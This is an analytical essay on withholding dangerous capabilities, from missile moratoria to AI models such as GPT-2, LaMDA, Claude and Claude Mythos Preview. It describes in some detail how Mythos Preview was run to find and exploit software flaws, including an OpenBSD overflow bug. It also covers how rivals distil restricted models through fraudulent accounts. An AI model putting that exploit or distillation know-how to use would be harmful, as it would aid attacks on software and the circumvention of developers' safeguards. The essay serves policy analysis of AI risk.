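American launchers began to appear abroad in 2023, when US forces took one to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise. In April 2024 the US Army brought Typhon, a launcher for Tomahawks and other missiles, to the Philippines for another exercise and left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced that American long-range missiles would start rotating through Germany in 2026. Putin said that Russia would consider itself free of its moratorium if they carried out the plan.

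On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called the strike a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets inside Russia. The INF Treaty would have banned a missile of that range, but Moscow still described its moratorium as in force. It could argue that launching a missile from a test range was not the same as deploying one in a region.

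Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. According to The Kyiv Independent, the Foreign Ministry said events were "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025) reported that the ministry cited the plans for Germany.

This went beyond the condition Putin had set in 2019, which required missiles to be in place. Russia could reasonably say that the Typhon in the Philippines met that condition, but the original promise applied region by region, so the launcher would have released Russia only in Asia. In Europe, Moscow was responding to American plans to deploy missiles. Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium* reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave another motive, telling Russian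 media that such methods were needed to "cool down overheated heads" in NATO capitals. Three days before the announcement, Putin had said that the first Oreshnik from serial production had entered service. Russia may therefore have ended the moratorium when it was ready to deploy and used American plans to justify the decision.

That October, Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, Washington was right about the missile's range. At the end of 2025 Russia and Belarus announced that Oreshnik missiles had gone on duty in Belarus, and in January 2026 Russia fired another at western Ukraine. As of late 2026, no treaty or declared moratorium appears to limit either side's missiles of this class.

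### Clear conditions and disputed facts

Putin's promise was the most clearly worded of the three. It specified the type of missile, whose missiles counted and where they had to be, while Carter asked for "restraint" and NATO for "concrete results". But the clear wording did not help, because Russia and NATO disagreed about whether Russia was already in breach when it made the promise. In the 1980s the two sides argued about which weapons to count, but American satellites could find the SS-20 bases and nobody doubted the missile's range. NATO could start with a vague demand and make it precise in negotiations because both sides were talking about the same missiles.

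None of the three conditions clearly stopped a rival's programme while the weapon stayed in reserve. The neutron bomb deferral brought a Soviet promise not to build a weapon of little use to the Soviet Union, and NATO's decision began to produce results only after the missiles were in Europe. Russia's moratorium may have made some European governments more reluctant to host American missiles before 2022, but the US Army went on developing them. It wanted them largely for a possible war with China, so even a Russian promise that everyone believed would not have removed the reason for building them. An AI company that makes its restraint depend on one competitor could have the same problem if that competitor is mainly worried about a third company.

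Russia used the Oreshnik missile in war while saying that it had not deployed it. A developer could likewise say that it had not deployed a withheld model, even though its own staff used it. A competitor that counted internal use as deployment would then consider itself released from its promise.

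## Language models held back before and after ChatGPT, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each trained a language model, a program that writes by predicting text, and kept it from the public for months or years. None of them promised in writing to wait for a rival, though some developers later did. But Google and Anthropic both released their models within four months of OpenAI launching its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022.

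### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding this version because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published only a much smaller model, without the training code or data.

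GPT-2 was very weak by present standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable. But OpenAI's staff were thinking partly of later models. A senior employee said afterwards that the field had to start changing its publication habits while this still looked like a joke, or it would not be ready when it mattered. They also wanted to speak before Google did. Google researchers had mentioned in January 2019 that a similar model might be used to write long, realistic articles, and OpenAI did not expect Google to draw attention to the risks.

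At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May 2019 it adopted what it called staged release. It published four versions of GPT-2 that year, each larger than the last: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, OpenAI hoped to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Meanwhile it gave four research groups access to the larger versions.

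OpenAI did not name a trigger for release, but other developers influenced its schedule. It released the 355-million-parameter version partly because it thought many others could already train a similar model.

### Copies by students and companies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had copied the largest model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google provided most of the computing power for free, which he later valued at about $43,000.

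Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy to explain the risks but did not fully persuade him. The argument that persuaded him came from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm but argued that developers of more dangerous systems would need a habit of taking their time, and Leahy did not want to be the person who broke that habit.

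His copy was also much worse than the original. In *Addendum* he compared the two by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, and found 43.8 for his model against 18.7 for GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and a published description of the method, but small differences in the training had made his model worse, which he thought would be easy to fix.

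In August, two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the full-size model that performed nearly as well, giving everyone access to a model of that size. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 of cloud computing, and noted that neither student had worked on language models before. The students had used about $500,000 of free computing to try ten variants, but the first was the best. In September, the software company Salesforce released a 1.6-billion-parameter model that users could steer more easily than GPT-2.

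Other developers also held back. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had copied GPT-2. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's release schedule, although AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overstated. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect it. They withheld the largest version until September, when they decided there was little reason to wait because similar models were already public.

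Google's cloud division supplied computing power to Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce. It had a commercial reason to, because models written for Google's chips would attract customers to those chips. A supplier can therefore profit from leakage even when the developers would prefer restraint. The division did, however, ask the Brown students to release their model quietly.

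OpenAI had trouble finding out what other developers were doing. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts" and had not known before the announcement how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. They recommended better communication between developers, since the effect of one developer's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide.

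### What OpenAI learned by waiting

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had seen no working code for doing so. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement, which publicized the danger, had given some of these people the idea. Because they monitored public forums, they could easily have missed a government or a careful criminal group.

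Tests of GPT-2 were less reassuring. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

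MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. By November, comparable models had been public for more than two months without visible misuse, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

Clark later came close to saying this. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that well-founded forecasts of AI risks do come true at some point, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. By then, anyone could train a copy of GPT-2's smallest version for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

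### Google holds LaMDA, then announces Bard

In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena but declined to release even a demonstration, because it had not solved the problems of safety and bias. At its developer conference in May 2021 Google showed a successor, LaMDA, conversing as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but did not let the public use it. From August 2022 Google let small groups try LaMDA in an app that restricted them to a few set exercises.

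Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the main engineers behind Google's Meena and LaMDA, left the company in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked their executives whether the company had missed an opportunity, according to CNBC's account of the meeting, carried in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had far more "reputational risk" in giving people wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that the company worried its system would give answers that sounded legitimate but could be badly wrong. Dean and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, also said that Google's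 models were as capable as OpenAI's. They attributed the delay to concern for Google's reputation and did not describe it as an attempt to avoid a race.

Dean added that Google did want to put its language models into real products. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. He said Google was opening it up because it needed feedback from outside testers, alongside its own tests, to bring the answers up to standard. He did not mention ChatGPT, but the timing is hard to explain without it, since Google could have used outside feedback just as well a year earlier.

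The next day, Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bard then made a factual error about a space telescope in a Google advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google employees questioned Pichai at a meeting in March, after what some of them considered a "demoralizing" demonstration (Mollman, 2023).

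Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported the following month that the head of the team reviewing Google's AI products had overruled her staff, who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed on their concerns and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

### Anthropic waits for another company to go first

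Dario Amodei and Clark helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and later left to co-found Anthropic. In the spring of 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and decided to use it for safety research before releasing it. It gave a few partner companies early access, then released Claude to the public on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, explains that the company had begun deploying Claude now that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Anthropic had not wanted to speed up the field by demonstrating a new capability, and its release would have less of that effect once OpenAI had demonstrated the capability first. Anthropic had informally held Claude in reserve until a rival's release prompted it to deploy.

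However, Anthropic published this explanation only after ChatGPT's release. In 2022 it had not announced Claude or told competitors what would lead it to release the model. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because its staff had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's withheld model helped prompt the launch that led Anthropic to stop withholding it.

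CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took a more favourable view in an October 2023 report on costly signals, which are actions that others find credible because the sender sacrifices something by taking them. CSET argued that Anthropic, by waiting for another company to release a comparable product, showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. Anthropic did sacrifice the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was then on OpenAI's board, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. But a signal works only if it reaches its audience in time, and in 2022 OpenAI knew too little about Claude to tell whether Anthropic was showing restraint or preparing a launch.

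The delay did not bind Anthropic afterwards either. Several people who had talked to Amodei understood that the company would stay near the frontier but let others release the strongest models first. Anthropic never made this a public commitment. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it told a questioner that it had no such policy and that the model was noticeably better than the existing state of the art.

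Anthropic kept Claude's weights from spreading, as far as anyone knows. In 2022, Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Time bought, or a worse rush

The delays may have given developers time to learn more about making chatbots safe. If Google had opened LaMDA to everyone in 2021, the commercial rush of 2023 might have started then. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method for training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and used it in the version of Claude it released three months later.

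Alternatively, the delays may have let OpenAI capture public attention first and made the later rush worse. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Google had to respond under pressure from its employees and shareholders. A company that had released a chatbot earlier, at a time of its own choosing, could have tested it without rushing and perhaps set a more careful example. Both accounts could be true, since waiting might have postponed the rush and also made it more intense.

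Internal records could help to separate them. Google's October 2022 plans for LaMDA would show whether it already intended to launch a chatbot in early 2023, and which tests it shortened or dropped after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg's report suggests that competition weakened Google's review, but it concerns only one decision. OpenAI's records from November 2022 would show how much the rumours about Anthropic mattered. Researchers could also look for safety work done during the delays that would have been impossible or much slower after a release. Most of the GPT-2 findings would not qualify, because the outside teams could have done the same studies on a public model.

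On present evidence, the GPT-2 delay did little harm and achieved little beyond practice, while the later delays made Google's response more hurried. It is much less clear whether an earlier launch by Google or Anthropic would have led to a calmer race, because it could have put the same pressure on OpenAI.

LaMDA was widely known in the industry, but Google's decision to withhold it had no visible restraining effect on competitors. Holding back a model can deter only rivals that expect to lose if its owner responds by releasing it. Microsoft had a small share of the search market and was glad to provoke Google into changing a business that Google dominated.

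The harm from these mistakes was also small by the standards of 2026. A chatbot that misinformed people about telescopes embarrassed its maker, but the models of early 2023 could do little on their own. Three years later, as CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could attack computer systems. A rival that rushed out a similar model could do far more damage.

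## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and how withheld capabilities spread

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason it gave in *Project Glasswing* (2026) was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, which it had never done for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Competitors had known of the first Claude only through rumours in 2022, but this time they knew roughly what Anthropic was holding back.

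### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider could abuse, and an exploit is a working attack that abuses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to search for unknown vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with the most promising, and ran the program to test their guesses. A final copy read the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

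In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, this search found a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a machine remotely. A computer receiving data reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a start number about 2³¹ away from the expected values. This made the arithmetic overflow, so the system treated the number as both below one limit and above another, and crashed. The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

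Building exploits was the bigger advance. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The simulated network had no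 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access, but they don't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

Some specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, gives Schneier some support. Mythos Preview found a single minor vulnerability in curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and raised four false alarms. The project's partners found far more vulnerabilities in other software, but they also spent far more on the search. The review's evidence on exploits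 supports Anthropic. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

### Why Anthropic disclosed it, and who got access

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the owners of important software to fix its flaws first. It could hardly have asked dozens of companies to do this while keeping the model secret. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

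The partners could use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source code or staging attacks on their own systems, and were to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which the price would be $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $125 per million written. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic required each of them to meet security standards before getting access, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

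Anthropic and its partners used the model from the start, so it was never in reserve. Anthropic made a wider release conditional on better safeguards, regardless of what competitors did, and decided for itself when it had met that condition. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

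Anthropic managed this by accepting safeguards much blunter than it wanted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and an older, weaker model answers those that concern cybersecurity or most topics in biology and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests too. Approved defenders received the same model without the cyber filters, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, then restored it.

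### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. It completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as an early version of Mythos Preview. But Epoch found that the version Glasswing partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

By 23 July, 15 weeks after the announcement, public models had caught up with the stronger version on this test. CAISI (2026), the American government's counterpart to AISI, reported with AISI that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, the best in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Some of the four may be Anthropic's own, since Fable 5 was public by then. A rival therefore matched Mythos Preview between two weeks and roughly four months after its announcement, depending on the version and the test.

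Within weeks, OpenAI put GPT-5.5, which had comparable capabilities, on general sale with safeguards in place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also adopted a staged-access scheme similar to Anthropic's for its cyber-capable models. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, so a member of the public would have got much less help with an attack.

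OpenAI must have trained most or all of GPT-5.5 before 7 April, so it can't have copied Mythos Preview or started the work because of the announcement. Two companies with similar methods, chips and staff reached similar abilities at about the same time, which did not require a leak. Perfect secrecy would have gained Anthropic very little against a rival this close.

### Stolen weights, staff and suppliers

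Leakage matters more for competitors further behind. Stealing the weights would help them most, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has stolen Mythos Preview's. The clearest precedents are leaks of models whose developers had shared the weights with selected users. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted its weights on an internet forum. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked almost as quickly in 2022.

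Hosting the model on machines the developer controls removes that risk, and Glasswing partners got access on those terms. But an intruder might still reach the machines. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology, according to a New York Times report the following year. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the law to require strong security for model weights, regular penetration testing, and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers.

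Withheld capabilities can spread through staff and suppliers, who already have inside access. The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models in January 2024. Two years later an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Employees can also legally take what they know to a new job, as the engineers who left Google to found Character.AI did.

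Glasswing required Anthropic to trust more people. Partners could reach the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, so containing it depended partly on those companies. About 200 organisations had access by the summer. A careless or dishonest employee at any of them could have let an outsider use the model, though probably not copy it.

### Distillation and the disputes of 2026

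A competitor can distil a model without access to its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well this can work. It took a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba, another Chinese company, and trained it further on examples generated by DeepSeek's own, much larger R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for a model of the same size trained by trial and error without R1's examples.

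That same month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

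If that is right, distillation can start within a day of release. It is harder to judge how much distillation helped the three companies. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the dispute, published totals but not the underlying records. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used to distil R1 into smaller models. A modest number of well-chosen exchanges could still be useful, for example to grade another model's answers.

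Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, provides some indirect evidence. In a test of building exploits for 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did so on none, although CAISI found it the strongest open-weight model so far. The AI news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. A model trained on another's outputs can learn only what those outputs contain, and the American companies were blocking requests for exploits. But Moonshot might also have had too few chips or found this skill harder to train.

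Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation. If a request appears to be part of a distillation attempt, the older model answers it, so the competitor collects training data from a weaker model.

### Knowing that it can be done

Rivals also learn from simply hearing that a capability exists. The best-documented case is o1, which OpenAI released in preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage.

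DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's debut, it published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model. The central step was simple. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarded correct answers, and found that the model learned to reason for longer without anyone showing it how. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the mathematics competition, and the full version of o1 scored 79.2 percent.

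R1 came close to o1 on some tasks but not on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 fell short of o1 on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and that no open-weight model had caught up on them 11 months after o1 appeared.

Distillation probably does not explain R1's reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden the text a competitor would most want to copy. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although some of the web pages it used contained them. It also trained one version of R1 without any examples of reasoning. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it did not learn everything from OpenAI's announcement either. But the announcement gave good reason to believe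 that applying such methods on a large scale would work well, which may have saved months for a company deciding how to use scarce chips.

### The gap to open-weight models

A withheld capability can no longer be controlled once an open-weight model matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by identifying which earlier closed model each open one resembled. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June, performed like Anthropic's best model of February on short tasks and its best model of the previous November on simulated attacks. That put it 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models during most of 2025.

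The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI in October 2026, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. It overlaps with the July estimate and is based on different tests, so the two do not show that the gap has widened. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag across all abilities at four months.

With a lag of 6 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. It might take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. By the summer, though, open-weight models were not far behind on AISI's simulated attack. About 14 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

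### What withholding protects and disclosure gives away

Withholding a model prevents competitors from distilling it, or nearly does if a few trusted partners have access, because competitors cannot collect outputs they never see. Disclosing that the model exists still gives them knowledge about it. A developer could prevent both by telling no one, but then it would not have a reserve. Keeping the strongest models internal, which people in the industry were debating in November 2026, also prevents distillation but doesn't stop news of the models from getting out.

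How much a disclosure helps rivals depends on what they are already doing. OpenAI's o1 pointed to a line of research on which most companies had not yet spent heavily. Carlini and colleagues revealed less about new directions for research. They wrote that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for cybersecurity, and that its skills in that area came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A competitor could conclude that it needed no special method and should keep improving its coding models, which it was going to do anyway.

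Disclosure can also be partial. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can recover the text from it. Once software maintainers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can check that it produces the same code. This proves that Anthropic had the finding in April without revealing it. A developer with a model in reserve could use the same method to prove that it has a capability, although rivals would have to wait for the proof. Schneier objected to the wait, complaining in May that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it.

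### Defenders first

The strongest case for Glasswing is that attackers and defenders can use the same tool. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did. People once worried that fuzzers, which feed random data to software until something breaks, would help attackers, but developers now use them routinely to find flaws before anyone else does. In the short run attackers could gain more, because they need only one flaw that nobody has fixed.

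*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper for a conference on game theory and security, models this argument as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. A laboratory moves first by choosing a release window, which determines how capable the defender and the attacker each are over time. The defender and attacker then compete. The defender's success depends on the gap between its capability and the attacker's, not on the level they share. If both get a better model on the same day, the defender may have to work harder just to maintain its position. If the defender gets it first, it gains a protective lead. A longer window gives more protection but delays the benefits for everyone else, and the laboratory's best choice balances the two.

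Timing matters because maintainers need time to fix the flaws a new model can find. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program whose maintainers can fix ten a week. Attackers start with 100 openings if everyone gets the model at once, but with 20 if the maintainers get it eight weeks earlier.

The argument depends on defenders being able to use their head start, and at first many could not. By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, were much slower to fix theirs. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. These were early figures, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But they suggest that adding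 people to write and check fixes would have protected software more than searching for more flaws.

A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Axios reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. In October 2026 Epoch used GLM-5.3, a weaker, open-weight model, to write working exploits from Firefox fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the better model can therefore lose part of its advantage in the days between publishing a fix and installing it everywhere.

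For cyber capabilities, releasing a model to defenders first still looks better than holding it in strict reserve. If Anthropic had locked Mythos Preview away until a rival deployed something similar, the flaws would have stayed in place until GPT-5.5 or a later model could find them. The head start also helps defenders whether or not any competitor shows restraint. It is less useful for a model that could help someone design a biological virus, because defenders have nothing comparable to repair.

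It is difficult to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme then had room for only about 200. In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. Each expansion protects more software but also gives thieves and distillers more accounts to target.

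## Company and government promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic did not make the release of Mythos-class models depend on competitors, but other promises in the industry do. A reserve pledge combines a promise to hold back for as long as rivals do with a right to deploy if they deploy. AI companies have several times written something like that right into their safety policies, usually as permission to relax safeguards when a competitor is less careful, but they have hardly ever included the promise to hold back.

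### OpenAI's right to relax its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying such a model. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

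Another developer might build or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to show this.

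The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work between two companies that both followed the rule. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, with one company at 9 and the other at 5. The first could drop to 6. The second could not then lower its own safeguards, because they would have to be stronger than the first company's. But a third developer that followed no rule and scored 1 would let both companies fall to 2, if they judged that this added little risk.

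That judgement is easier to defend for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little risk. But if models might do harm on their own initiative, each poorly controlled one adds another chance of an accident.

It is also unclear what a rival has to do to trigger the condition. OpenAI's announcement refers to a developer that "releases a high-risk system", a line that drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. The framework itself uses the phrase "develop or release", so an unreleased model could count, although OpenAI would struggle to confirm how a rival protects a model used only internally.

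OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to that judgement.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group and can act without its advice. The board can reverse a decision, but neither the rival nor anyone else outside the company has a right of reply. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it merely allows or encourages. They concluded that it guarantees no risk mitigation practices. OpenAI does write that High models "must have safeguards", but the chief executive can accept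 whatever risk remains.

### What Anthropic made conditional in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

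Anthropic's promise was always partly conditional. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, the company said it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI published a similar clause six months later.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use the model, or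 stolen weights, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard alone.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, accepts the logic but objects that Anthropic replaced the only line that could have prevented a release with a line that only documents the release.

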